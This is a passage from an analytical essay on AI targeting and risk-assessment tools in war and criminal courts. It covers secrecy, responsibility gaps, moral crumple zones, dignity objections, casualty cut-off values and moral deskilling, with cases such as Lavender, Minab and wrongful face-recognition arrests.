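Military lawyers can object before an attack. The First Additional Protocol requires states to make legal advisers available to commanders when necessary. But these advisers have no duty to argue for the target and usually see the same file as everyone else. An army could assign an officer to argue that the target is a civilian and give that officer time to look for evidence. This would be feasible for a planned strike on a building, but not for a strike on a missile launcher that is about to move.

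*Weapons reviewers* examine the tool instead of the target. The Protocol requires its members to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Reviewers could demand error rates for journalists or refuse to approve a tool that had never been tested on rejected targets, but they could not detect a wrong entry on a list the tool produces a year later. It is also debatable whether this duty covers software that only recommends targets.

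*Legislators* can see classified material and attach conditions to funding, but they are unlikely to examine individual targets before a strike.

In *inquiries after the event*, investigators can visit the site and question survivors, so they are the most likely to learn what the target would have said. These inquiries come too late to help him, and others can learn from them only if the findings become public. The findings of the Pentagon's inquiry into Minab have not.

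### The double black box

Deeks calls an unexplained model used in a secret operation a "double black box", a phrase she used in her 2018 article and as the title of her book, *The Double Black Box* (2025). The outer box is the secrecy of national security work, which executive power and extensive classification protect from scrutiny. The inner box is an AI system whose reasoning even its developers may not understand (Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja, 2025).

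Official secrecy and the opacity of the model each make the other harder to overcome. Suppose a senator with security clearance asks why a strike hit a particular house. If the officer can say only that the model gave the house a high score, the senator learns very little despite having clearance. A university researcher might be able to explain the model but lacks the clearance to examine it. The few people with both the access and the expertise mostly work for the military or its contractors, and the contractors may also have trade secrets to protect.

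In her 2018 article, Deeks recommends that the military be as open as possible about how, when and why it uses predictive algorithms, and on what legal basis. She argues that this would improve both its decisions and public support. Outsiders could then challenge a policy, such as treating all of an armed group's employees as fighters, but they still couldn't check whether the military had mistaken a particular clerk for a fighter.

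### How far the replies hold

Rudin argues that courts should avoid complex models. She says publicly available models predict reoffending as accurately as COMPAS, so courts gain nothing from a secret one. Two studies support her. Abrahamson's opinion in *Loomis* cites a 2014 study in which a model using only sex, age, age at first arrest and number of prior arrests did as well as COMPAS. Dressel and Farid later got a similar result with two factors. A short formula also leaves less room for clerical error than COMPAS's long questionnaire.

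A short points table works well for court records, which are already lists of numbers and categories. It is much less promising for drone video, since nobody can write one that recognises a truck from above. An army could still use a complex model to find the truck and a simple written rule to decide what other evidence it needs before treating the truck as a target. A simple score can still be unfair or wrong, but its faults are easier to find.

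Others reply that human reasons are opaque too. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, examines the biases of human judges alongside those of the tools. A judge may not know why a defendant struck him as dangerous, and the reasons he gives may have little to do with what influenced him. The *Loomis* ruling depended on the judge's claim that he would have given the same sentence without the score, which nobody could verify. An open algorithm is easier to check, because an expert can change one answer and run it again.

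But a judge has to state reasons, and a defendant can answer them even if they are incomplete. If a judge says he is refusing probation because the defendant has failed on it four times, the defence can show that it was only twice, or an appeals court can rule the reason improper. A secret score gives the defence much less to answer, so the reply is quite a good defence of published algorithms but a very weak one of secret algorithms.

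The strongest defence of secrecy is that disclosure can help an enemy. A courier who knew which habits SKYNET looked for could have changed them. Unlike the harm that Northpointe feared, the damage from such a disclosure could not be repaired with money. Secrecy is therefore justified for current target lists, intelligence sources and the details of how a tool selects people.

A government can keep evidence secret from the person it affects and still let someone else challenge it. In some British national security hearings, security-cleared lawyers called special advocates see the secret evidence and argue for that person. They generally can't discuss it with him once they have seen it, so they may miss an innocent explanation that only he could give. But they can still notice that a source is old or that two reports contradict each other.

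The defence of secrecy is much weaker for general facts about a tool, such as how often its flags proved wrong, whether anyone tested it on journalists and aid workers, and how long reviewers spend on each name. A fighter could hardly avoid detection by knowing that one name in ten was flagged wrongly, though an enemy might learn something from a detailed breakdown of the errors.

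## Responsibility for a wrong result

Even when a wrong strike or arrest becomes public, it can be unclear who should answer for it, because engineers built the software but an officer approved the action. Some philosophers conclude that machines can do harm for which nobody is responsible. When a tool only gives advice, more often several people share the responsibility but few of them can be held legally accountable.

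### The argument for a gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the way people normally divide responsibility for machines. An operator who follows the manual answers for the result, because the manual tells her what the machine will do. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer answers for it. Matthias thinks this breaks down when a machine keeps learning while in use. One of his examples is a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The lift has changed its own settings since it left the factory, so the manufacturer could not have predicted the delay. In general:

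1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she knew the relevant facts and had enough control to choose otherwise.
2. Neither the maker nor the operator of a learning machine can predict or control everything it does.
3. Therefore some of the harm it does is nobody's responsibility.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies a similar argument to war. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime. Sparrow argues:

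1. An army may use a weapon only if somebody can fairly answer for the deaths it typically causes.
2. The programmers cannot answer for a choice they could neither predict nor control, especially if they warned the buyer that the weapon might attack the wrong targets.
3. The commander cannot, because her orders influence a truly autonomous weapon but do not determine what it does.
4. The machine cannot, because punishment requires a capacity to suffer.
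5. Therefore armies should not use such weapons.

The first premise rests partly on respect. Sparrow thinks an army that kills people without anyone answering for their deaths treats them like vermin. The premise also rests on consequences, since nobody can prosecute a war crime without a defendant.

### What human approval changes

Both arguments are about machines that act without approval. A decision support system leaves the choice to a person, who seems to be the responsible agent missing in those cases.

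In a footnote about software that detects lung cancer, Matthias considered having a human expert check every diagnosis and take responsibility for it. He objected that buyers want the software for places that have no expert. This objection does not fit courts and armies, which have experts and want software to make them faster. But he also argues that nobody can properly supervise a machine that has more information than its operator or works too fast for her. An officer with 20 seconds to review each name on a list may be in that position.

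Sparrow accepts that human approval avoids his dilemma for now, but he sees a version of it in the case of a fighter pilot whose screen labels other aircraft "friend" or "foe". He asks whether we can hold the pilot responsible for shooting if a label is wrong.

The pilot chose freely, so whether she is to blame depends on whether she should have known better. If she couldn't check the label, her ignorance excuses her. But somebody else decided that she wouldn't be able to check it, so someone may still be responsible.

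The second step of Matthias's argument is also weaker for many of these tools. The Public Safety Assessment's points do not change while a court uses it, and anyone with access could have read the false entry that led to the Minab strike. His argument fits language models better, since their makers cannot predict every answer.

### Many hands and the moral crumple zone

Some philosophers think the problem is that too many people are responsible. When dozens of people each contribute a little to a harm, each can blame the others. Drinkall notes the concern that teams of people and AI systems distribute agency in ways that obscure responsibility. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) proposes splitting the concept of a responsibility gap into "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments".

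People can also blame the wrong person for a system's failure. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses its title term for a person who takes the blame despite having had only limited control over the system. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Blaming the nearest operator instead protects the technology's reputation.

One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot handed over control, and a pilot raised the nose until the plane stalled. At one point the angle was so extreme that the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. When a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again. Reporters wrote mostly about the pilots' confusion and much less about the sensors, which Airbus already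 knew could ice up and had begun to replace on other planes.

Elish also discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Its software had misclassified the victim, and Uber's system had disabled the car's own emergency braking, but news coverage soon focused on the safety driver, who had been looking down. Prosecutors declined to charge the company. In 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

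These operators did make mistakes, and the label should not excuse people who had a real chance to prevent the harm. Elish writes about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability, and does not think every automated system creates a crumple zone. When the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the blame fell on the manufacturer. It took months of investigation to uncover the accidents, and the technicians could not see the malfunction.

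A targeting officer or detective is more exposed to blame than those technicians because a log records her approval. Whether she deserves it depends on what she and the others involved knew and could control.

### A wrong strike

At Minab, the people who maintained the target database probably had the best chance to prevent the error. They had several years to connect an analyst's note about the site to the entry it contradicted. American military law punishes dereliction of duty, even when it is only negligent. But a prosecutor would need to show that a particular service member had a duty to correct this entry and neglected it.

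Maven's developers could have made it warn users about old intelligence, but they probably knew nothing about this site. Palantir, the vendor, says it is not responsible for the data or for finding flaws in it. Its moral responsibility depends largely on whether it knew that staff expected the software to find such flaws. The Los Angeles Times reports that former senior military officials now work for Palantir, some inside Central Command's headquarters, so the company may have had a good opportunity to find out.

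Palantir would probably answer a lawsuit with the government contractor defence, which the US Supreme Court recognised in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). The defence protects a supplier of military equipment if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier disclosed any dangers that it knew about and the government did not. The check that Palantir added after the strike would not help the families much, because American courts generally do not accept a later improvement as proof of an earlier defect.

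The staff who approved the target apparently believed it was a naval facility. The statute of the International Criminal Court, which neither the United States nor Iran has joined, requires intent for the crime of attacking civilians, so an honest mistake about the target is normally a defence. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia also accepted recklessness as sufficient, but not negligence. The UN fact-finding mission's claim that the failure went beyond negligence is therefore especially important. A senior American official replied that the United States "does not target civilians", which addresses intent but not recklessness.

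The commanders had the most control over the conditions because they set the pace and left the civilian-harm team out of the planning. Commanders who order an attack knowing that the target is civilian are directly liable. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders are also liable for crimes by subordinates under their effective control if they knew or had reason to know of the crimes and failed to prevent or punish them.

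Command responsibility is a poor fit for bad advice from software, because a prosecutor would first have to prove that someone under the commander committed a crime with a guilty mind. A program cannot commit a crime, and staff who made an honest mistake may not have committed one either. The commander might still be guilty of dereliction, or morally to blame for making such a mistake likely.

The state is the easiest party to hold responsible in principle. It is legally responsible for what its armed forces do, so a breach of the duty to verify targets is enough to establish its responsibility, even if nobody can identify the individual at fault. But the families would have difficulty finding a court to hear their claim. American law bars damages claims arising from the combat activities of US forces in wartime, and the United States has ended a friendship treaty that Iran once used to sue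 it at the International Court of Justice.

### A wrongful arrest

Suppose an American detective runs a blurred image through face recognition software, which ranks an innocent man first. A witness picks the man's photo from a lineup, and the detective arrests him. The table shows who is responsible for the arrest under the usual American rules.

| Possible bearer | Knowledge and control | What liability would require |
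|---|---|---|
| Keeper of the photo database | Decides whose photos to include but knows nothing about this case | A breach of a duty to the arrested man, which is hard to show if his photo was genuine |
| Developer | Knows how the software performs on blurred images and can make it reject them | Carelessness that caused the arrest; the employer would usually pay |
| Vendor | Controls the warnings and default settings, and may know how police use the results | A defect or carelessness that caused the arrest, although the vendor may have warned that a match is only a lead |
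| Police chief | Writes the rules and should know how detectives use matches | Wrongdoing of her own; the city pays only if its policy or custom caused the arrest |
| Detective | Knows how poor the image is and can look for other evidence | An arrest without probable cause that clearly established law forbade; a federal crime requires a wilful violation of rights |
| State | Can regulate police use and set up a compensation fund | Consent to a lawsuit, or a state law that allows one; the main federal civil rights statute does not allow damages claims against a state |

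It is much more reasonable to blame the detective than the staff at Minab if she had time to check an alibi or phone records. If her department taught her that a match and a lineup are enough, she is closer to a crumple zone, taking the blame for a mistake that the chief had more control over than she did.

The law may still leave the arrested man without compensation. The detective owes no damages if no earlier ruling made it clear that such an arrest was illegal, and the city owes none if the man cannot trace the arrest to its policy or custom. Both could be morally responsible, so the gap between moral responsibility and legal liability comes from the legal rules rather than the software. A judge who jails someone based on a wrong risk score has even stronger protection, with absolute immunity from damages.

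### Whether a gap exists or matters

Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, argues that the case for a responsibility gap fails even for autonomous weapons, because it wrongly assumes that commanders have no control over whether these weapons inflict harm. He also defends the more general idea that superiors can be responsible because they are in command. A commander who decides whether, where and when to use a weapon has some control over the harm it does, even if she cannot control everything it does. She has more control over a staff that uses decision support, because she can give them more time or tell them to ignore the tool.

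Someone who orders 1,000 strikes based on old intelligence has more control over the risk of mistakes than over any particular mistake. She can foresee that some strikes will hit the wrong building, but not which ones. She may deserve blame for taking that risk without being as guilty as someone who knowingly bombs a school.

Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, asks those who believe in such gaps to explain more clearly when they occur and why they matter. He tries to answer two main worries, that gaps have bad consequences and that they violate the rules of just war. He thinks we need not be very concerned even if some gaps exist.

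Königs is right that a society can compensate victims and repair software without finding a culprit. Matthias himself points out that taxes and insurance already cover accidents that are nobody's fault. But someone must have a reason to make the repair. An intelligence agency is more likely to leave a false entry in its database if it loses nothing by doing so. A financial penalty could give the agency a reason to correct the entry without settling who deserves blame.

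Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, reject Sparrow's conclusion by comparing weapons with other engineered systems. The designers of a bridge must achieve a certain degree of reliability, which is its "tolerance level". If the bridge collapses in conditions it should have withstood, the engineer, the inspector or the driver of an overweight truck is to blame. Perhaps nobody is to blame if it collapses in a flood expected once in 300 years, because the money for a stronger bridge was better spent elsewhere.

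Simpson and Müller argue that if a weapon attacks, say, one civilian for every 100 fighters, nobody would be blameworthy for the civilian's death as long as the weapon met two conditions. Civilians must face less risk than they would from an all-human force, and the risk must be as low as technology allows. Public authorities would have to set the acceptable level of risk and test the weapon, engineers would have to build it to that standard, and commanders would have to use it only as intended. Simpson and Müller therefore favor regulating such weapons rather than banning them.

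Their first condition is hard to meet because it concerns a civilian's total risk, not just the share of flags that are wrong. Software that errs less often than analysts still fails if the army uses it to attack so many more targets that civilians face more danger overall. Commanders also cannot excuse a death as a tolerable failure unless someone has set a tolerance level and tested whether the system meets it. The Israeli officer who said that an army must accept Lavender's margin of error would need both that level and that test.

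### Payment without proof of fault

Simpson and Müller accept that someone may owe compensation for a harm without being to blame for it. Their example is a drug company whose useful medicine has a rare but serious side effect.

The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has applied a similar idea to war. In a 2016 article she argued that autonomous weapons could do things that look like war crimes even though no one acted intentionally or recklessly. She proposed "war torts", which would make states liable for serious violations of the law of war without proof that any individual was guilty. In a 2022 article she extended the idea to lawful attacks that harm civilians, whatever the weapon.

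Crootof's proposal suits decision support well. A family would not have to find out which analyst read which screen, so the secrecy of the system would matter less. The state would pay, and it is also the party that can buy better software, connect its databases and slow down its staff.

A rich state might treat the payments as a price for careless attacks. Keeping criminal liability for people who act intentionally or recklessly, as Crootof intends, would address this. It is less clear why states would agree to the scheme or who would make them pay. Families would still need to prove whose weapon killed their relatives, which can be difficult when the attacker says nothing.

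### What has happened in practice

States sometimes pay without admitting fault. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians who died when the USS *Vincennes* shot down their airliner, but it did not accept legal liability.

Individuals have rarely faced serious consequences for mistaken American strikes. In 2015 an American gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. Its targeting system had first directed the crew to an empty field, and they then mistook the hospital for their intended target. The military disciplined 16 people but charged nobody with a crime because it concluded that the mistake was unintentional. A drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in 2021, and the Pentagon decided to punish no one.

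By late September 2026 the United States had not publicly accepted responsibility for the Minab strike. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, ordered the investigation into his own command's attack, and in May he promised Congress transparency. The report remains unpublished, so outsiders cannot tell whether it recommends discipline or payments to the families. In July President Trump told Fox News he did not think anybody would ever be able to say what had happened.

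Victims of wrongful arrests have had somewhat more success, because they can sue in ordinary courts. In 2024 the city of Detroit, not the software's vendor, paid $300,000 to settle the case of Robert Williams, whom its police had arrested after a false face match. The settlement also included the city's new limits on photo lineups, which a federal court can enforce for four years. The Pentagon expanded its civilian-harm teams after the Kabul strike, but no court order protected the teams when Defence Secretary Hegseth dismantled most of them.

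## Respect for persons and killing or punishing at scale

Some critics would object to targeting software even if it made few mistakes, worked equally well for every group and came with a fund for the families of anyone an army killed by accident. They argue that an army fails to respect a person when it decides from a data profile whether he lives, and that an army that can find targets easily will kill people it would otherwise have left alone.

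### The dignity argument

Philosophers and campaigners developed the argument about respect mainly against autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch objects that the algorithms in such weapons "reduce people to data points". The philosopher Peter Asaro gave an influential version in 2012, which Sharkey (2018) summarises in a survey of the debate. It runs roughly as follows:

1. The law of war needs interpretation, unlike the rules of chess, and it requires whoever applies it to consider what an attack will cost in human lives.
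2. Only a person can do this, because a machine does not understand what it means for someone to die.
3. Killing someone without considering this is arbitrary, even if he is a lawful target.
4. Therefore no machine should decide to kill, however accurate it is.

Under ICRC guidance, a civilian becomes a lawful target only if his actions are harmful enough, cause the harm directly and are meant to help one side against the other. Someone has to decide whether a villager who brings fighters water, or ammunition, meets those tests.

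According to Sharkey, Christof Heyns, a former UN investigator of unlawful killings, argued that an autonomous weapon reduces the target to an object to be destroyed, with no chance of appealing to the enemy's humanity. He also thought that such attacks compromise the dignity of the people in whose name an army carries them out, because those people give up the chance to make a moral decision.

Asaro accepts software that only advises, and he would have a machine assist soldiers if it could tell fighters from civilians better than they can. His argument therefore applies to decision support only when the person who approves an attack does not really consider the decision. That would include an officer who approves names in seconds, even if every name were correct. Under the same argument, a careful reviewer has to do more than check the facts. She may be certain that a man is a fighter and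 still need to consider whether the army has to kill him at home that night.

### Acting for the right reasons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argue that autonomous weapons would be objectionable even if they made moral decisions as well as people do. They imagine a racist who joins the army to kill people he hates but attacks only lawful targets. Most of us would not want an army to send him if it could send someone else. They explain this by saying that whoever makes decisions about life and death should act for the right reasons, and that a machine cannot act for reasons at all. They allow that an autonomous weapon might still be justified if it made far fewer mistakes than soldiers.

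In *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022), Garry Young replies that real soldiers often fall short of the ideal. He would rather send a weapon that cannot act for the wrong reason than troops who will probably, but not certainly, act for the right one. *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons* also rejects the argument.

With decision support, a person does act for a reason, but it may be a poor one. An officer might approve a strike because the target commands a rocket unit, because his score was above the threshold, or because she has 40 more names to get through. Only his command of the unit helps to justify killing him. If Purves and his co-authors are right, an approval based on the score alone is objectionable even when the score is correct.

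### What a human decider does for the dead

The obvious reply is that people who are killed gain nothing from having a human make the decision. If a machine would halve a civilian's risk of being killed compared with an army of thoughtful officers, he would have good reason to choose the machine.

It is also hard to say which weapons the dignity objection applies to. Artillery and cruise missile crews usually do not see the people they kill. The Strategy Bridge's *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (2018) points out that outsiders often could not tell whether a person or a machine had decided to attack, and so could not say whether the attack had violated anyone's dignity.

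The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher, whose criticism Sharkey discusses, thinks dignity belongs to individuals and consists of a few basic rights, such as not being severely humiliated. He denies that an attack by a machine is humiliating in itself. He accepts that living in constant dread of such an attack could violate a civilian's dignity, but people can also live in dread of piloted drones. Sharkey concludes that autonomous weapons are not unique in offending dignity.

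In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow finds the theoretical foundations of the argument from respect weaker than critics of autonomous weapons have sometimes claimed, but strong enough to justify a ban. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins admit in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* (2020) that critics have struggled to explain why it matters whether a person or a machine kills a soldier. They suggest that using autonomous weapons violates a "martial contract" between combatants. That could explain a soldier's complaint but not a civilian's, because civilians never entered into the contract.

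The reply shows that respect is not worth a large number of lives, but not that it is worth nothing. If a judge chose a sentence by tossing a coin, the defendant could still complain about how she had treated him, even if the sentence happened to be the one he deserved.

### Punishment as communication

For sentencing, Antony Duff's theory of punishment explains more clearly why it matters who decides. In *Punishment, Communication, and Community* (2001), he argues that punishment should communicate to an offender that he did wrong, in the hope that he will repent, reform and make amends. A trial calls him to answer a charge, which he can admit, deny or explain. This requires someone who can judge what he did, hear his answer and blame him, which a computer would not do by printing the same words of blame.

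Suppose a judge gives a burglar four years in prison for the burglary and a fifth because of his risk score. With the first four years she can express how serious the crime was, but with the fifth she tells him only that people like him tend to reoffend, which he cannot repent of. By Duff's standard, the extra year fails as punishment even if the score is accurate and the judge set the sentence herself. Human approval is therefore not enough, because what she communicates matters too. Using the score to choose a treatment programme is much less objectionable.

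In practice, many criminal sentences communicate very little. Most American convictions come from plea bargains, and a hearing may last only a few minutes. This does not refute Duff, because he offers an ideal by which to criticise such practices, but a court without software may also fail his test. People who think prison exists mainly to prevent crime will also reject his starting point. Few drivers feel insulted when a camera fines them for speeding, so the need for a human judge seems to grow with the seriousness of the blame.

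### Systematic killing

Renic and Schwarz (2023), in *Crimes of Dispassion*, are less concerned with a single decision than with what happens when killing becomes a system. They argue that it degrades both the people it targets and those who operate it. Sorting people into fixed categories hides the individual differences that might show someone should be spared. For the operators, they draw on the psychologist Herbert Kelman, who in 1973 described three processes that weaken people's inhibitions against violence:

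- authorization, in which someone obeys an authority instead of judging for himself;
- routinization, in which he concentrates on the details of a task and has few occasions to question it;
- dehumanization, in which he stops seeing the victims as people, and becomes less of a moral agent himself.

Renic and Schwarz think autonomous weapons intensify all three, because operators defer to a machine that seems neutral and superior, and the work is divided into small technical steps.

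Their evidence is historical. In Vietnam, the American military measured success by the number of enemies killed, which encouraged troops to count almost anyone as an enemy. The American drone programme began with a promise to kill only confirmed, top-level terrorists, but its standards slipped as strikes became routine. One intelligence source said a target became "just a 'selector' to an analyst", meaning an identifier such as a phone number. Barack Obama later said that the machinery of the programme "started becoming too easy" and that he had to impose reforms.

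These cases show that routine can loosen standards, but they do not isolate the effect of software. A quota caused much of the harm in Vietnam without machine learning. Obama's reforms suggest that a government can also make a routine stricter. Renic and Schwarz themselves note that many drone operators found the work intimate and distressing, and that the dehumanization occurred mostly at the level of policy.

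*Crimes of Dispassion* is about autonomous weapons, but Schwarz makes a similar argument about decision support in Tank's interview *Elke Schwarz*. She says that tools such as Lavender and the Gospel embed people in an accelerated chain of action that erodes moral restraint.

Defenders of military AI reply that people often behave worse without it, because they kill from rage and fear. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that machines could be designed never to seek revenge. Article 36, which campaigns for limits on autonomous weapons, describes his argument in *War criminality* (2022) but disputes his conclusion. According to *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems*, Arkin relies mainly on a 2006 survey of American troops in Iraq by the Army's surgeon general. About one in ten of them admitted to mistreating civilians or needlessly damaging their property, and those with high levels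 of anger were about twice as likely to have mistreated civilians.

The argument that software could reduce atrocities by removing anger is a serious one for soldiers on patrol, but it applies less clearly to staff who compile target lists in an office, where nobody is shooting at them. Renic and Schwarz also answer that some of the worst killing in history was cold and methodical, so removing anger removes only one cause of atrocity.

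One of the Israeli officers who described Lavender to journalists in 2024 gave both sides some support. He said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had just lost a friend. He and his colleagues had all lost people on 7 October, he added, and "the machine did it coldly. And that made it easier."

### A number in place of a judgement

Armies have sometimes simplified the proportionality assessment with a non-combatant casualty cut-off value. This is the number of expected civilian deaths below which a strike may go ahead without higher-level approval (Dorsey, 2025, *Proportionality under Pressure*). The United States used such values, as did some of its allies in the campaign against Islamic State. For the 2003 invasion of Iraq the number was 30, according to Marc Garlasco, who worked on the Pentagon's leadership targets at the time. A strike expected to kill that many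 civilians needed approval from the defence secretary or the president. The US military has since abandoned the cut-off.

The officers who spoke to +972 said the Israeli military permitted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant in the early weeks of the Gaza war, and more than 100 for a senior commander. One of them, whom Dorsey quotes, said that in practice "the principle of proportionality did not exist". The New York Times reported in December 2024 that an order on 7 October 2023 allowed officers to risk up to 20 civilian lives in each strike, and that the limit had rarely reached ten in earlier wars. The military says it follows the rule of proportionality.

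Dorsey argues that such numbers displace the judgement the law requires. A commander is supposed to weigh each attack in context, but a strike that falls below the number can look as if someone has already weighed it. She expects AI to make this worse, because software can produce many casualty estimates quickly and commanders may anchor on the first figure they see, even when later information contradicts it.

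A limit on expected civilian deaths per strike does not account for the strike's military advantage or whether the deaths are avoidable. In an invented example, the limit is 20 and two strikes are each expected to kill 12 civilians. One would hit a commander who is directing rocket fire at a town. The other would hit a clerk in the same armed group while he is at home among his neighbours, although the army could wait until he goes out. Both strikes are under the limit, but the second could easily be unlawful because it has a much smaller military advantage and the deaths are avoidable.

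In the cut-off's defence, it was meant to determine who had to approve a strike, not whether the strike was lawful, and requiring a senior official to approve the deadliest strikes can restrain junior ones. Commanders also need some idea of how many people may die to assess proportionality. Dorsey accepts that software can sometimes help to protect civilians. But the cut-off becomes a problem when staff treat a limit on their authority as a number of deaths they are allowed to cause.

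A limit on deaths per target also does not limit the total. Twenty deaths for each of the 37,000 names reportedly on Lavender's list would come to 740,000, about a third of Gaza's population. Nobody has suggested that the military intended this, but every one of those deaths would have been within the reported limit. Any limit on the total therefore had to come from something else, such as the number of targets that staff could prepare.

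### When a list becomes a workload

Police lists can have a similar effect. After a murder, people are far more likely to ask why the police had not visited the killer if his name was on a list. A list also turns each name into a task, so a police chief can measure how many of the names officers have dealt with.

The sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, scored residents on their criminal records, including arrests that did not lead to convictions, and sent deputies to repeatedly visit those it considered likely to offend. The Tampa Bay Times reported in 2020 that deputies had made more than 12,500 of these visits in five years. Deputies fined some families for violations such as overgrown grass or missing house numbers. In 2024 the office settled a lawsuit and admitted that it had violated residents' constitutional rights.

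Better predictions would not have solved this. Even if deputies had been right that someone was likely to steal a car, they would still have had no good reason to inspect his mother's lawn. They visited because of the list, and once they were at the door they looked for something to do.

The pressure a list creates is not inevitable and depends on the list's length and on whether superiors ask officers what they have done about each name. London's V100 programme limits its list to 100 names and begins with reported offences that detectives can investigate. In Chicago, many commanders largely ignored their list in its first year.

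### Fewer deaths per strike, more deaths in total

A hard case for both objections is a tool that halves civilian deaths per strike but leads the army using it to triple its strikes.

| | Strikes | Civilian deaths per strike | Total civilian deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| With the tool, same number of strikes | 100 | 0.5 | 50 |
| With the tool, three times as many strikes | 300 | 0.5 | 150 |

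If the army keeps to 100 strikes, the objection about scale does not apply, and the tool saves 50 people. The objection about respect then looks weak, because it would be hard to justify to those 50 people a more human procedure that would have killed them. Asaro avoids this difficulty because he would let officers use the tool as long as they considered each attack.

If an army halves the expected civilian deaths per strike from one to 0.5 but triples its strikes from 100 to 300, total expected deaths rise from 100 to 150. The law of war may not prevent this, because it assesses proportionality attack by attack. If the original strikes were proportionate, the safer ones are easier to justify, so all 300 could be lawful.

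Defenders of the tool can fairly credit the software with saving 50 lives in strikes on the original targets and blame commanders for the 100 deaths caused by their decision to launch 200 more strikes. But the tool made that decision possible. A shortage of analysts used to limit the number of strikes without anyone having to choose a limit. Renic and Schwarz cite John Emery's term for such delays, "meaningful inefficiencies", which leave people room to deliberate. An army that removes these delays could set its own limit on strikes instead.

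The extra strikes might also do more good than harm. If a war ends once an army has destroyed 1,000 targets, the tool reduces civilian deaths from 1,000 to 500 and ends the war sooner. Or the extra targets might be rocket crews who would otherwise have killed more than 100 people. The extra strikes are much harder to justify if the army chose the most important targets first and the additional ones are men it would previously have ignored. The Israeli officers' accounts of strikes on the homes of junior militants resemble this last case.

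The objection about scale is also connected to the one about respect for persons, because if the same staff have to approve three times as many strikes, they have a third as long to consider each one.

### Loss of moral skill

In *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2015), the philosopher Shannon Vallor compares moral judgement to a craft learned through practice. Machinists lost skills when factories automated their work, and she thinks people could likewise eventually lose the ability to recognise what matters in a situation and act on it. Young officers who have always worked from recommendations might never develop that ability. Vallor does not think this is inevitable, since technology could also help people practise moral skills.

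*Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints* (2026) connects moral deskilling with Kelman's account of routine and dehumanization. Dorsey warns that commanders who repeatedly follow recommendations may become worse at judging proportionality. They would then also learn less from past strikes and cope less well if the software failed. She recommends training throughout a system's life.

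Direct evidence is lacking, but people do lose other skills. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors in Poland who had begun to use AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the tool was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. The comparison was not randomised, so other changes may have contributed. Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator and found that their hand-flying skills had held up fairly well despite years of automation. The pilots had more trouble keeping track of where the plane was and recognising when an instrument had failed, which is closer to a targeting officer's work.

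None of this measures moral skill. A researcher can count the growths that a doctor missed, but people often disagree about whether 12 deaths are excessive. Judges in Kentucky and Virginia gradually returned to their old habits after courts introduced risk scores, so they had evidently not lost them, but they had formed those habits long before the scores arrived. Shanahan's account of the counterterrorism years suggests that targeting skills can also decline without AI. An army could test for the effect by having officers assess old strike plans without software, once before they start using it and again after a year. Experienced commanders would then grade the reasoning without knowing when each officer wrote it.

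## What carries over between criminal courts and war

Most of the good evidence about these tools comes from courts and police forces, but the worst harm happens in war. Armies could avoid some mistakes if the findings from courts also apply to war, and they could copy some of the safeguards. Deeks, who teaches law at the University of Virginia, argued this in 2018, six years before Israeli officers described Lavender to journalists.

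### Deeks's argument and predictions

She argued roughly as follows:

1. Courts, police forces and armies all have to predict who will do harm, and where, from incomplete information.
2. Courts and police already use software for this, so armies will want similar tools.
3. The civilian tools have known faults, including poor data, bias, secrecy and users who trust them too much.
4. Armies face fewer legal limits and less outside oversight, so the same faults would be harder to find and correct.
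5. Therefore armies should explain publicly which laws and policies govern their tools, before a controversy forces them to.

Deeks bases the last step on the years after 11 September 2001, when the United States ran secret prisons and used harsh interrogation methods. In her view, secrecy made the criticism worse once these programmes became public, and allies became less willing to cooperate. Later administrations published much of their legal reasoning about strikes and detention without unduly hampering operations. This argument rests on self-interest, so it has less force for a government that expects to keep its secrets or does not mind the criticism.

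She expected armies to adopt software that recommends whom to target, where to patrol and how long to hold a detainee. The prediction about targeting has clearly come true. According to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026), Israel used AI to detect hundreds of thousands of targets between October 2023 and the end of 2025, though not all of these were necessarily struck. Human Rights Watch also cites ASGARD, a prototype that British forces tested in Estonia in 2025. Its backers say it can cut the targeting process from hours or days to minutes.

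The prediction about patrols has partly come true. Raven Sentry forecast attacks in Afghanistan, much as PredPol forecast burglaries, and the American military had already used an algorithm in 2006 to anticipate where insurgents in Iraq would plant bombs. The prediction about detention remains unconfirmed, though Deeks wrote in a follow-up post for the ICRC's blog that armies might already be using such tools in secret.

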